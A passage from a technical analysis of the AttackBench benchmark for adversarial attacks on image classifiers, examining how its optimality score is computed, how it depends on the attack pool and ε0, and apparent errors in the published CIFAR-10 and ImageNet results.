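| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The reference is better than either attack because each attack wins on two inputs.

The evaluator has to take the smallest distance for each input. Combining the two robustness curves isn't enough, because a curve shows how many inputs survive at each perturbation size but not which ones. In order of size, A's distances are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and B's are 1, 2, 4 and 4. Taking the lower curve at every size gives the curve of an attack with distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the reference has 1, 1, 3 and 4. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues describe the reference as a "lower envelope" of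 the attacks' results, which a reader could take to mean the lower of the curves. But the algorithm in Cinà and colleagues' AttackBench paper takes the minimum for each input. Adding an attack to an existing reference therefore requires the distance for every input, not just the published curves.

AttackBench identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that it can match results across attacks that process the images in different orders. A wrapper around the model counts queries (forward and backward passes) and stops an attack after 2,000. AttackBench records the distance of the smallest successful perturbation found during the run. Many attack programs instead return their last perturbation, which may be larger, so the same program can give worse results outside AttackBench.

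Computing the reference distance takes far more computation than running any of the attacks compared with it. Cinà and colleagues ran 42 ℓ2 implementations on their CIFAR-10 models, so up to 84,000 queries went into each image's reference distance. To match the reference on every image, a single attack would have to find equally small perturbations with only 2,000 queries per image.

### From the curves to a score

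A strong attack's robustness curve falls early, which leaves a small area under it. AttackBench measures this area from zero to ε0, the smallest perturbation size at which the reference curve reaches zero:

area = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε0

At ε0, the pool has fooled the model on every input, so ε0 is the largest distance in the reference. In the example it is 4.

Areas from different models aren't comparable, because a model that gets many unperturbed images wrong starts with a lower curve. AttackBench therefore subtracts each area from a rectangle with width ε0 and height ρ, the model's accuracy on unperturbed images. The rectangle is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds below ε0. The optimality score is

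score = (ρ · ε0 − area of the attack) / (ρ · ε0 − area of the reference)

An attack that never succeeds below ε0 scores 0, and an attack with the same curve as the reference scores 1. The AttackBench paper calls this score "local optimality". *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "Attack Optimality Index" and calls the reference the "attack frontier".

The AttackBench paper prints the formula with ρ(ε0) where the version above has ρ. This must be a mistake, since the paper's text describes ρ as the clean accuracy. The reference's robust accuracy at ε0 is zero by definition, so using it would reduce the formula to the attack's area divided by the reference's area. That ratio is 1.11 for A and 1.22 for B, so the attack with the larger area would get the higher score. Scionis and colleagues write ρ(0), which is unambiguous.

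### The same score as a sum over inputs

An input with distance d keeps the curve 1/N higher, where N is the number of inputs, until ε reaches d. Up to ε0, it therefore adds min(d, ε0) / N to the area. An input that the model already gets wrong has d = 0 and adds nothing. The rectangle contains ε0 / N for every correctly classified input, so

ρ · ε0 − area = (1/N) · Σ (ε0 − min(d, ε0)), summed over the correctly classified inputs

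The factor 1/N cancels when one such sum is divided by another. With r for an input's reference distance, which is never larger than ε0, the score becomes

score = Σ (ε0 − min(d, ε0)) / Σ (ε0 − r)

This form needs no curves and no numerical integration. For the example, with ε0 = 4:

| Input | A: 4 − min(d, 4) | B: 4 − min(d, 4) | Reference: 4 − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
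| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 | 7 |

A scores 6/7 = 0.857 and B scores 5/7 = 0.714. The areas give the same result. The area is 2.5 for A, 2.75 for B and 2.25 for the reference, and the rectangle's area is 4, so A's score is (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.25) = 0.857.

The sums must leave out inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Each of these would add ε0 to both the numerator and the denominator and push every score towards 1. Including one such input would raise A's score from 0.857 to 10/11 = 0.909.

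The last column of the table also shows how much each input contributes to the score. Inputs 1 and 2, where the model is easiest to fool, account for six of the seven points. Input 4 sets ε0 and accounts for none, so A would score 0.857 whether its distance there were 4, 6 or 600.

The score treats an attack that finds no adversarial example for an input as if it had found one at distance ε0. This keeps the score finite and counts failures, which an average of distances or gaps can leave out without the reader noticing. But an adversarial example slightly farther away than ε0 also counts the same as finding none. And if every attack in the pool fails on even one input, the reference curve never reaches zero and ε0 doesn't exist. AttackBench avoided this problem because, for each norm and data set, at least one attack fooled the models on practically every image.

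### Why the score is not a gap

A's gaps relative to the reference are 0%, 100%, 0% and 50%, which average 37.5%, so its score of 0.857 doesn't mean it is "14% from optimal". B's gaps are 100%, 0%, 33% and 0%, which average 33.3%, so B has a smaller average gap than A despite its lower score.

The two measures give different results for two reasons. A gap divides the excess distance by the input's own reference distance, while the score divides the total excess by a total that depends on ε0. The score also leaves out any excess beyond ε0. Capping A's distance of 6 at 4 removes its 50% gap on input 4, and without that gap A's average would be lower than B's.

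No fixed rule converts a score into a gap. Suppose that every input but one has a reference distance of 1, that the remaining input sets ε0, and that an attack has the same relative gap g on all the others. Its score is then 1 − g / (ε0 − 1), as long as its distances stay below ε0:

| ε0 | Score with a 10% gap | Score with a 50% gap | Score with a 100% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0 |
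| 5 | 0.975 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.947 |

An attack whose perturbations are twice as large as the reference can score anywhere from 0 to 0.947 in this table. A score of 0.975 could mean a gap of 10% or about 50%. Readers can't tell which without knowing how large ε0 is compared with a typical reference distance.

### Averaging over models

An attack may suit one model and fail on another. An attack designed to break a particular defence could top a ranking based on that defence alone. AttackBench therefore calculates the score separately for each model and takes the mean:

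average optimality score = (1/M) · Σ score on model m, for M models

Cinà and colleagues call this "global optimality" and use it to rank attacks separately for each norm and data set. They used five CIFAR-10 models: one with no defence, one from certified training, two from forms of adversarial training, and one with a defence that hides useful gradients. They also used four ImageNet models, one undefended and three adversarially trained.

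Each model has the same weight in the mean, which is an advantage over averaging the distances themselves, where the most robust model would dominate. But a model with a very large ε0 still has little effect on the ranking, because almost every attack scores near 1 on it.

An average also hides which models an attack does badly on. An attack with scores of 0.99 and 0.71 on two models has the same average as one with 0.85 on both, but it would be a poor choice for evaluating a defence like the second model. Each model's score should therefore appear next to the average.

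### What happens when the pool changes

Suppose a third attack finds a distance of 0.5 on input 1 and equals the reference on the other three inputs. The reference becomes 0.5, 1, 3 and 4, and its sum rises from 7 to 7.5. A's score drops from 0.857 to 6/7.5 = 0.80 and B's from 0.714 to 0.667, although neither attack has changed.

As long as ε0 stays the same, a better reference lowers all scores on a model by the same factor, so the ranking on that model doesn't change. But the factor differs between models, so the ranking by average score can change.

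A score can rise if the new attack improves the reference on the input that sets ε0. Suppose the new attack finds a distance of 3.5 on input 4 and matches the old reference on the other inputs. Then ε0 is 3.5 and the reference sum is 5.5. A's sum is 4.5 and its score falls to 0.818, while B's sum is 4 and its score rises from 0.714 to 0.727. So a higher score in a newer version of the benchmark doesn't necessarily mean a better attack, and an attack's score against the true distances could be higher than its score against an incomplete pool.

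Gaps are easier to interpret here. Since r can't be smaller than d*, an attack's gap relative to r is at most its optimality gap. If r exceeds d* by a fraction h on some input, an attack with a gap of g relative to r has an optimality gap of (1 + g)(1 + h) − 1 on that input. With g = 10% and h = 4%, the optimality gap is 14.4%.

The attack being scored normally belongs to the pool, which helps it. An attack alone in its pool scores exactly 1. In a small pool, an attack that supplies most of the minimum distances is largely being compared with itself. The evaluator can check how much this matters by leaving the attack out of the reference. If B alone is the reference, A scores 6/5 = 1.2. A score above 1 means the attack improves on everything else in the pool.

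The two published pools differ considerably. AttackBench uses 20 attacks, many of them in several implementations taken from public libraries and the designers' own code, usually with default settings. Scionis and colleagues use seven attacks, three to six of which apply to any one norm, but run them in many variants. In addition to its basic run, each attack targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, and most attacks also start from five random points. Each run has 1,000 queries, compared with 2,000 in AttackBench. Both groups calculate the same score but measure it against different references, so a 0.95 from one pool is not equivalent to a 0.95 from the other.

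When a researcher adds a new attack to AttackBench by uploading a file with its distances, the benchmark updates the reference and recalculates every score without running the older attacks again. The reference is therefore always the best available, but an attack's score can change from one month to the next. Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool, which keeps scores comparable, but the reference becomes outdated as better attacks appear. Saving the distances for every image makes it possible to update the reference and keep scores comparable, because anyone can then recalculate an old score against the new reference.

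### How one robust input can reverse the ranking

Now add a fifth input to the original four, on which A and B both find a distance of 20. It doesn't favour either attack, but it raises ε0 from 4 to 20:

| | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for the reference | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four inputs, ε0 = 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0.857 | 0.714 |
| Five inputs, ε0 = 20 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 0.958 | 0.972 |

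Both scores rise and B overtakes A. With ε0 = 4, A's distance of 6 on input 4 was capped and did not lower its score, but with ε0 = 20 the two extra units count in full. Both scores are now close to 1 because excess distances of one or two units are small compared with 20.

When no distance exceeds ε0, as here, the formula simplifies to

score = 1 − (mean distance of the attack − mean of the reference) / (ε0 − mean of the reference)

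The score then ranks attacks on a model in the same order as their mean distances. AttackBench was meant to improve on the usual summary figures, including the mean, but in this case the score only adds a scale from 0 to 1.

The reversal would disappear if a third attack did better on the fifth input, finding a distance of 4, and equalled the reference elsewhere. ε0 would then return to 4, and A would again lead B by 0.857 to 0.714. The order of A and B can therefore depend on how well another attack does on a single image.

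Cinà and colleagues say the dependence on ε0 is intentional. They consider a milder penalty appropriate when ε0 is large, because a large ε0 indicates a robust model, for which small perturbations are harder to find. This argument is less convincing because ε0 is the distance of the most robust image in the test set rather than that of a typical image. It can be raised by one unusual image or by one image on which every attack in the pool did badly.

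The number of images also matters, because the maximum of a larger sample tends to be larger. AttackBench uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 from ImageNet, while Scionis and colleagues use 1,000 for each model and norm. Even with identical pools, the larger test set would usually have a higher ε0 and therefore somewhat higher scores.

To check whether a ranking depends on a few extreme images, an evaluator can recalculate the scores with a lower limit, such as the 95th percentile of the reference distances, without rerunning any attacks. The evaluator must also cap reference distances above this limit, in the same way as the attack's distances. If two attacks swap ranks, the evaluator should report both results and not declare either attack better overall.

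### Adversarial examples that the whole pool misses

The reference contains only distances that some attack has found. Suppose the true smallest distances in the four-input example are half the reference distances, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and no attack in the pool finds them. An attack that returned 1, 1, 3 and 4 would match the reference and score 1, but its optimality gap would be 100% on every input.

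If the true distances were the reference, ε0 would be 2 and this attack would score 0.571. A and B would both score 0.286, so A's lead over B would also disappear. We could not detect these differences from the pool's results alone.

A score of 1 therefore means that an attack is as good as the best of the pool, apart from possible differences at ε0 and beyond, but not that it is optimal. The AttackBench paper calls the reference an empirical estimate, but also says that an attack with an average score of 1 finds the minimal perturbation for every input on every model. Scionis and colleagues are more careful. They describe the score as relative to a predefined pool, and the distances that attacks find as upper bounds on the true minimum distances.

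Attacks are likely to miss the same examples if they work in similar ways. Every attack in AttackBench follows the gradient of some loss, and many share the same step rules. If the gradient points away from the nearest adversarial example, it does so for all of these attacks, at least near the original image. Different losses, starting points and step sizes help an attack get around this, but the pool's failures still aren't independent. Whole groups of attacks missed the same examples in the SoundnessBench and BaB-Attack experiments.

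This problem should be worst for the AttackBench model that hides useful gradients. Cinà and colleagues included it to test how well attacks work against such a defence, and note that gradient-free attacks can break it. But the reference for this model also comes from gradient-based attacks alone. If the defence causes all of them to miss smaller perturbations, the reference is too high and their scores look better than they should. In the ℓ0 norm, five of the six implementations scored higher on this model than on the undefended one. This is consistent with a shared failure, but a different ε0 could also cause it, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

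### Over 100 implementations

AttackBench answers doubts about the reference in two ways. First, Cinà and colleagues point to the size of their pool, which combines over 100 attacks, while earlier evaluations typically compared far fewer and didn't combine them. This is an improvement, because adding attacks can only lower the reference distances or leave them unchanged.

But "over 100" counts implementations for all norms together. The reference for any one norm rests on fewer:

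| Norm | Implementations on CIFAR-10 | Implementations on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 6 | 6 |
| ℓ1 | 21 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 42 | 9 |
| ℓ∞ | 33 | 10 |

The 102 implementations are versions of only 20 attacks. A second version of an attack can find smaller perturbations if its settings are better, but it follows the same strategy and will tend to get stuck in the same places. The six ℓ0 implementations cover five attacks, because two are versions of FMN. The highest-ranked ℓ0 attack, σ-zero, which several of AttackBench's designers helped develop, averages 0.998 on ImageNet. With a pool this small, σ-zero probably supplies most of the reference distances, so its score provides little information about how close it is to the true optimum.

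To save computation, Cinà and colleagues left out some attacks on ImageNet that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. But a low average score isn't a safe reason to remove an attack from a reference, as Marro and Lombardi's MNIST results for the Brendel & Bethge attack show. Before dropping an attack, an evaluator should count the images on which it alone supplies the minimum and measure how much the reference would rise without it.

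The designers also answer that the reference will improve as researchers submit new attacks. The method allows this, but in September 2025 the AttackBench website by Cinà, Rony and Pintor still described the same 20 attacks and 102 implementations as the paper. If the new attacks are all gradient-based, they also won't help much with the failures that such attacks share.

Neither answer measures how far the reference is from d*. That distance is still unknown if the reference stops improving as the pool grows, because the reference may have reached the true optimum or all the attacks may be missing the same examples.

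### How to test the reference

Researchers could measure a pool's error directly on small networks whose exact distances are known. Marro and Lombardi's pool of seven methods came within 5% of the exact distances on average. Running AttackBench's 33 ℓ∞ implementations on the same public networks and images would show how close the larger pool comes. This would test the pool in only one norm and on networks far smaller than those it is normally used on, so a small error there wouldn't guarantee a small error on ImageNet.

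On larger networks, a certified lower bound can put an upper limit on the reference's error, as it does on an attack's gap. The AttackBench model that used certified training is the natural one to start with, because such training often makes bounds tighter.

When no useful bound exists, a different kind of attack can still show that the reference is too high, such as BaB-Attack or random search, which misleading gradients don't affect. The evaluator should run such an attack on a random sample of images and report how often it finds a smaller distance than the reference, and how much smaller. Any smaller distance proves that the reference was too high for that image. If the attack finds none, the reference may be accurate, or the attack may be too weak to find closer examples. Testing the attack on planted examples beforehand helps to distinguish these two cases.

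Cinà and colleagues leave gradient-free attacks to future work and expect them to require few changes to the benchmark. Scionis and colleagues list the absence of these attacks as a limitation and say that their framework does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. Other kinds of attack are easy to add to the reference, which needs only a distance for each image, but it is harder to compare how much computation they use. A query currently means a forward or a backward pass, but random search needs only forward passes, and BaB-Attack spends much of its time in a solver.

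### What to report with a score

A reader can interpret an optimality score only if the report also gives:

- **The pool**: every attack with its version and settings, the queries allowed for each run, and the date of the reference. The report should say whether the scored attack is in the pool and for what share of images it alone supplies the minimum.
- **The test**: the norm, the models and their clean accuracy, and the exact images.
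- **The value of ε0 for each model**, the median reference distance for comparison, and the scores with a lower limit if the ranking changes.
- **The scores on individual models**, along with the average.
- **The gaps relative to the reference**, with their mean and median, and the number of images on which the attack found nothing.
- **Any check of the reference itself** against exact distances, certified bounds or attacks of a different kind. If there was none, the report should call the result "close to the best of the pool" and not "close to optimal".

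For attack A in the four-input example, the entry could read: "0.857 against a pool of two attacks including A itself; ε0 = 4, median reference distance 2; mean gap relative to the reference 37.5%, median 25%; no failed inputs; reference not checked." Also publishing the distance for each input would let others recalculate all these figures when a better attack appears.

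## How close common attacks come under an equal query budget

In attack papers, each method usually runs for as many steps as its designers chose, so a new attack may do better only because it ran longer. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to remove that advantage by limiting every attack to 2,000 queries (forward or backward passes) per image. The tables here show optimality scores multiplied by 100, as in AttackBench.

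### The wrapper and the size search

AttackBench enforces the limit without changing the attack's code. It puts a wrapper around the model, and the attack runs on the wrapped model as if it were the original. In the extended version of their paper, Cinà and colleagues explain what the wrapper does for each image:

1. It sets the query counter to zero.
2. It passes the attack's inputs to the model, returns the true outputs and gradients, and counts each pass.
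3. It saves the closest input so far that fools the model.
4. After 2,000 queries, it returns only correct predictions and gradients of zero.

Step 4 lets the attack finish without crashing, although it can no longer make progress. The wrapper counts queries separately for each image in a batch because some images may reach the limit before others.

Most minimum-norm attacks need one forward and one backward pass per step, so they get 1,000 steps. Fixed-budget attacks have to share the 2,000 queries among several perturbation sizes. AttackBench runs them at ten sizes, using the search by doubling, halving and bisection described earlier. It starts at 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞. If an ℓ∞ attack can fool the model on some image from 9.7/255 upwards, the search goes like this:

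| Run | ε × 255 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | failure |
| 5 | 16 | success |
| 6 | 12 | success |
| 7 | 10 | success |
| 8 | 9 | failure |
| 9 | 9.5 | failure |
| 10 | 9.75 | success |

The search adds less than 3% to the distance because its final interval, from 9.5 to 9.75, is narrow. The number of steps matters more. Each of the ten runs has only about 100 steps, while a minimum-norm attack can use 1,000 steps to improve one perturbation. Still, 100 is high by earlier standards. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) also used a binary search over ε, with 20 iterations per size for attacks with full access to the model.

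Cinà and colleagues kept the default settings of the 102 implementations, with the main exception of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Most versions of that attack run for 10,000 steps at each of several penalty weights, so the team shortened the whole search to fit within 2,000 queries.

They attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on five models:

| Model | Defence | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
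| C1 | none | 94.8% |
| C2 | certified training | 39% |
| C3 | adversarial training meant to generalise to unseen attacks | 89.9% |
| C4 | activations that hide useful gradients | 65.5% |
| C5 | adversarial training with data augmentation | 92.4% |

The accuracies are inferred from the success rates of an attack program that left every image unchanged. Cinà and colleagues ran only 35 implementations on ImageNet, using 5,000 images and four models.

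### The average scores

The table gives the average score of the best implementation of each attack that made the published top five on either data set. A dash means the attack was not in the top five on ImageNet.

| Norm | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| ℓ0 | VFGA | 80.2 | 71.2 |
| ℓ0 | PGD for ℓ0 | 66.7 | 39.2 |
| ℓ0 | PDPGD | 39.3 | 53.6 |
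| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| ℓ1 | APGD | 90.9 | 98.0 |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 90.4 | – |
| ℓ1 | Targeted APGD | 85.4 | 94.8 |
| ℓ1 | EAD | 72 | 90.7 |
| ℓ1 | ALMA | 70 | 92.5 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| ℓ2 | APGD | 92.9 | 95.9 |
| ℓ2 | Targeted APGD | 92.2 | 98.1 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD | 91.7 | – |
| ℓ2 | FMN | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| ℓ2 | BIM | 88.3 | 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD | 97.5 | 97.0 |
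| ℓ∞ | BIM | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| ℓ∞ | PGD | 93.2 | – |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | 90.8 | 98.2 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 90.4 | 98.2 |

σ-zero replaces the ℓ0 norm, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation. PDPGD, PDGD and ALMA adjust the weight of the misclassification constraint as they run. EAD is a penalty attack like Carlini and Wagner's, with an ℓ1 term in its objective. VFGA is an ℓ0 attack that relies on random sampling and stops early. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

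No attack averages 100, so for every attack there are images on which another finds a smaller perturbation. The choice of attack matters most in ℓ0, where σ-zero leads by more than 12 points on both data sets. It matters much less in ℓ2, where the CIFAR-10 averages in the table are within five points of each other. Success in one norm does not reliably predict success in another. For example, PDPGD leads in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 but scores only 39.3 in ℓ0.

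The smallest differences between attacks mean very little. Targeted APGD leads APGD by 0.1 points in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, but APGD led 98.5 to 97.7 in a separate test with one image per batch.

Scores are mostly higher on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that large images are easier to attack well. Models C2 and C4 pull the CIFAR-10 averages down, and the ImageNet set has no model with certified training or hidden gradients. On the other three CIFAR-10 models, DDN averages 97.5, close to its 98.6 on ImageNet. The ImageNet reference also comes from fewer implementations, which can make every attack look better.

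DeepFool performs poorly in AttackBench, where Foolbox's version averages 46.8 in ℓ∞, one of the lowest scores in that norm. But in Marro and Lombardi's exact measurements, it had the smallest ℓ∞ gap of any single attack on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's linear approximations probably fitted their small, shallow networks much better. The ranking from small networks is therefore not a reliable guide to choosing an attack for a full-sized one.

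### What the query counts and running times show

The next table compares the score with the average number of passes per image and the running time:

| Data set and norm | Attack | Score | Forward | Backward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD | 97.6 | 629 | 584 | 626 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | PGD | 93.2 | 1,000 | 990 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | FGSM | 62.9 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
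| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | 995 | 995 | 280 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | APGD | 90.9 | 775 | 755 | 892 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | EAD | 72 | 385 | 197 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | FGSM, adapted to ℓ1 | 28 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | 999 | 999 | 292 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ0 | VFGA | 80.2 | 388 | 18 | 106 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | APGD | 98.0 | 693 | 673 | 1,086 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | PDPGD | 97.3 | 999 | 999 | 339 |
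| ImageNet, ℓ1 | EAD | 90.7 | 403 | 206 | 78 |
| ImageNet, ℓ0 | σ-zero | 99.8 | 999 | 999 | 345 |
| ImageNet, ℓ0 | VFGA | 71.2 | 928 | 44 | 76 |

FGSM takes a single step at each perturbation size and uses 60 queries, 3% of the limit. It scores 62.9 in ℓ∞, the norm it was designed for, but only 28 in ℓ1. It computes one gradient per size, so its 20 backward passes imply a search over 20 sizes, not the ten in the described procedure.

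EAD has the best trade-off between score and runtime in the table. On ImageNet it scores 7.3 points less than APGD but takes about a fourteenth of the time, while on CIFAR-10 it trails by 19 points. VFGA uses a fifth of σ-zero's queries on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it needs more than twice as many queries as it did on CIFAR-10, and its success rate falls from 94.4% to 63.6%.

In ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scores 0.7 points higher than PDPGD but takes three times as long, although it makes fewer queries. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between effectiveness and running time. The extra time seems to come more from the implementation than from the attack itself. The search for the smallest perturbation size needs a different ε for each image, and only one of the six attack libraries, AdvLib, accepts different values within one batch. On model C5 in ℓ1,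 the designers' version of APGD scored 97 in 892 seconds, and AdvLib's scored 96 in 284 seconds. With one image per batch, the leading ℓ∞ attacks all took between 9 and 12 seconds.

APGD's lower query count is not a real saving either. It checks each image first and skips those that the model already gets wrong, while PDPGD spends queries on them too. On model C2, 39% of images are classified correctly. If APGD makes 1,010 forward passes on each of these and 20 on each of the others, the average is

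0.39 × 1,010 + 0.61 × 20 = 406

Cinà and colleagues report exactly 406 for APGD on this model. With 990 backward passes for each correctly classified image, the average is 386, which also matches the reported count. The same calculation reproduces APGD's counts on the other four CIFAR-10 models. APGD therefore uses all 2,000 queries on every image it attacks. A fair comparison of query counts has to leave out images that the model misclassifies without an attack.

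The times also need careful interpretation. For CIFAR-10, the published scores and query counts are averages over the models, but the time is that of the slowest model. Cinà and colleagues call it the total running time, but it can't cover the whole test set, because an attack on one image at a time could not make over 1,000 passes on each of 10,000 images in ten seconds. The times are most likely per batch, which means 128 images on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 test set has 79 batches, so an attack that needs 280 seconds per batch would take about six hours on one model with the NVIDIA V100 graphics card they used.

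### What a single limit hides

Two attacks that reach the same distances after 2,000 queries get the same score, even if one got close much sooner. One may come within 1% of its final distance after 200 queries, while the other is still improving when it reaches the limit. The reported query count may also be 2,000 for both, so someone who can run only 200 queries per image can't tell from these figures which attack to choose.

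The limit may also favour minimum-norm attacks. Cinà and colleagues justify the limit by citing earlier work in which 1,000 steps were enough for attacks to converge. Fixed-budget attacks have only about 100 steps at each perturbation size, so that evidence doesn't apply to them directly. APGD does well anyway, but with more steps it might do better, and a slower attack might rise in the ranking.

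By default, some attacks schedule their step sizes for a certain number of iterations, and others stop long before the 2,000-query limit. An attack may therefore score low because its default settings don't suit that budget, even if it would do well with other settings.

Researchers could address the first problem by saving the best distance after 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 queries and scoring each one against the same reference. The wrapper already keeps the best perturbation found so far, so this would need little extra code for minimum-norm attacks. For fixed-budget attacks, a separate run at each limit would be fairer, because the size search uses its first queries to find a rough range. Counting a backward pass as equal to a forward pass is also an approximation, because a backward pass usually takes longer.

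### How much the score depends on the model

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the ℓ2 scores of six attacks on the five CIFAR-10 models:

| Attack | C1, undefended | C2, certified | C3, adversarial | C4, hidden gradients | C5, adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
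| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

FAB's scores vary the most across the five models, with 97.4 on C3 and 1.2 on C4, so its average of 75.4 doesn't describe its performance on any of them. FAB eventually fools C4 on 98.2% of images despite its low score there. AttackBench counts a success at any perturbation size, so an attack can have a very high success rate even when nearly all its perturbations are larger than the largest in the reference.

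ALMA scores highest of all 42 ℓ2 implementations on C5, but 37.6 on C4. Someone evaluating a model like C5 would have good reason to choose ALMA, despite its modest average.

DDN and APGD have the same average, but DDN scores 7.6 points higher on C2 and 9.6 points lower on C4, a model whose defence is designed to mislead gradients. Without C4, DDN would lead by 95.3 to 92.9.

Attack scores also vary across the five models. On C5, 14 of the 42 ℓ2 implementations score above 95, while on C2 none scores above 88.7. The reference for C2 must therefore combine small perturbations from several attacks.

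### Scores that the formula does not allow

Some published entries can't be right. The version of APGD in TorchAttacks, one of the six libraries, scored 66.2 in ℓ2 on the undefended model with a success rate of 5.2%. It averaged one forward pass and no backward passes per image, so it never used a gradient. The 5.2% are the images that the model already misclassified. Because the attack fooled the model on no other images, its robustness curve is flat and its score should be zero.

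The other models show the same pattern. In ℓ∞ on model C4, three programs that found few or no adversarial examples received very different scores:

| Program | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| APGD from TorchAttacks | 34.5% | 56.4 |
| Brendel & Bethge from the ART library | 34.5% | 56.4 |
| Brendel & Bethge from Foolbox | 42.8% | 6.6 |

The model gets 34.5% of images wrong without an attack, and the first two programs changed no predictions. The third found adversarial examples for a further 8% of images and scored 50 points lower.

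The way AttackBench computes the area under the curve could explain this. An attack that finds nothing provides only two points: the model's ordinary accuracy at ε = 0, and zero at ε0, if the program treats each failure as a success at that distance. The curve should stay flat between them and drop at ε0. If the program joins the two points with a straight line, the area is half the rectangle instead of all of it, and the score becomes

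score of an attack that finds nothing = (ρ · ε0 / 2) / (ρ · ε0 − area of the reference)

This is always at least 50%. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, 13 entries have success rates equal to the model's ordinary error, and they score from 56.1 to 70.9. The Foolbox result also fits this explanation. A few adversarial examples at large distances keep the curve high until it reaches them, so the area is close to the whole rectangle and the score is near zero. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers, and checking the code that calculates the area would confirm or refute it.

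The fault hardly affects attacks that fool the models on nearly every image, including most of the top-ranked ones, but it distorts the lower part of the ranking. TorchAttacks' APGD averages 63 in ℓ2 and 61 in ℓ∞ without attacking anything, well above DeepFool's 41 and 47. The fault may also have raised VFGA's 71.2 on ImageNet. APGD's query counts imply that the four ImageNet models classify about 68% of images correctly, so VFGA's overall success rate of 63.6% means it fooled them on fewer than half of the correctly classified images.

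The APGD program itself seems to work, since Cinà and colleagues list the TorchAttacks version among those that match the original when each batch holds one image. The failure therefore probably arises when the program handles several images at once. Readers can check for this before using the scores by comparing the success rate with the model's ordinary error. If the two are equal, the attack did nothing and its score is meaningless.

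Three smaller inconsistencies affect how the published tables should be read:

- On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the row labelled EAD contains ALMA's results. EAD's own scores average 72, with 385 forward and 197 backward passes, instead of the printed 70, 923 and 923.
- For APGD in ℓ2 on ImageNet, the table groups the designers' version with AdvLib's at 95.9, but the text gives the designers' version only 36.2.
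- The paper reports 815 experiments, but the numbers it gives for the two data sets are 510 and 140, which add up to 650.

### Turning the scores into distances

If the straight-line explanation is right, the faulty entries are useful, because they reveal how large ε0 is compared with the average reference distance. A score can then be converted into a relative excess. With s for the attack's score and s₀ for the score of a program that found nothing on the same model and norm, both as fractions of 1,

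(mean distance of the attack − mean of the reference) / mean of the reference = (1 − s) / (2s₀ − 1)

DDN scores 0.98 on C1 in ℓ2, where the program that found nothing scores 0.662. The excess is 0.02 / 0.324, or about 6%. The same calculation for four attacks gives:

| Model | DDN, ℓ2 | APGD, ℓ2 | Targeted APGD, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, undefended | 6% | 6% | 2% | 10% |
| C2, certified | 59% | 98% | 13% | 32% |
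| C3, adversarial | 8% | 14% | 16% | 12% |
| C4, hidden gradients | 138% | 59% | 41% | 141% |
| C5, adversarial | 8% | 10% | 1% | 16% |

These gaps are differences between mean distances, not averages of the gaps on individual images. They are measured against the best of the pool rather than the true smallest perturbations, and they are lower limits where an attack's distances exceed ε0.

On the undefended and adversarially trained models, the four attacks come within 1% to 16% of the reference. PGD's 10% to 16% is similar to the 11% to 20% that Marro and Lombardi measured against exact optima. This similarity makes the converted figures plausible but doesn't confirm them, because the networks are very different.

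On the other two models, the attacks perform much worse than their scores suggest. DDN scores 83.2 on C4, but its mean distance there is more than twice that of the reference. APGD scores 81.1 on C2, where its mean distance is almost twice that of the reference. The excess that corresponds to one point also varies by model, and in ℓ2 it is about 3% on C1 but 8% on C4.

### New attacks and the leaderboard since 2025

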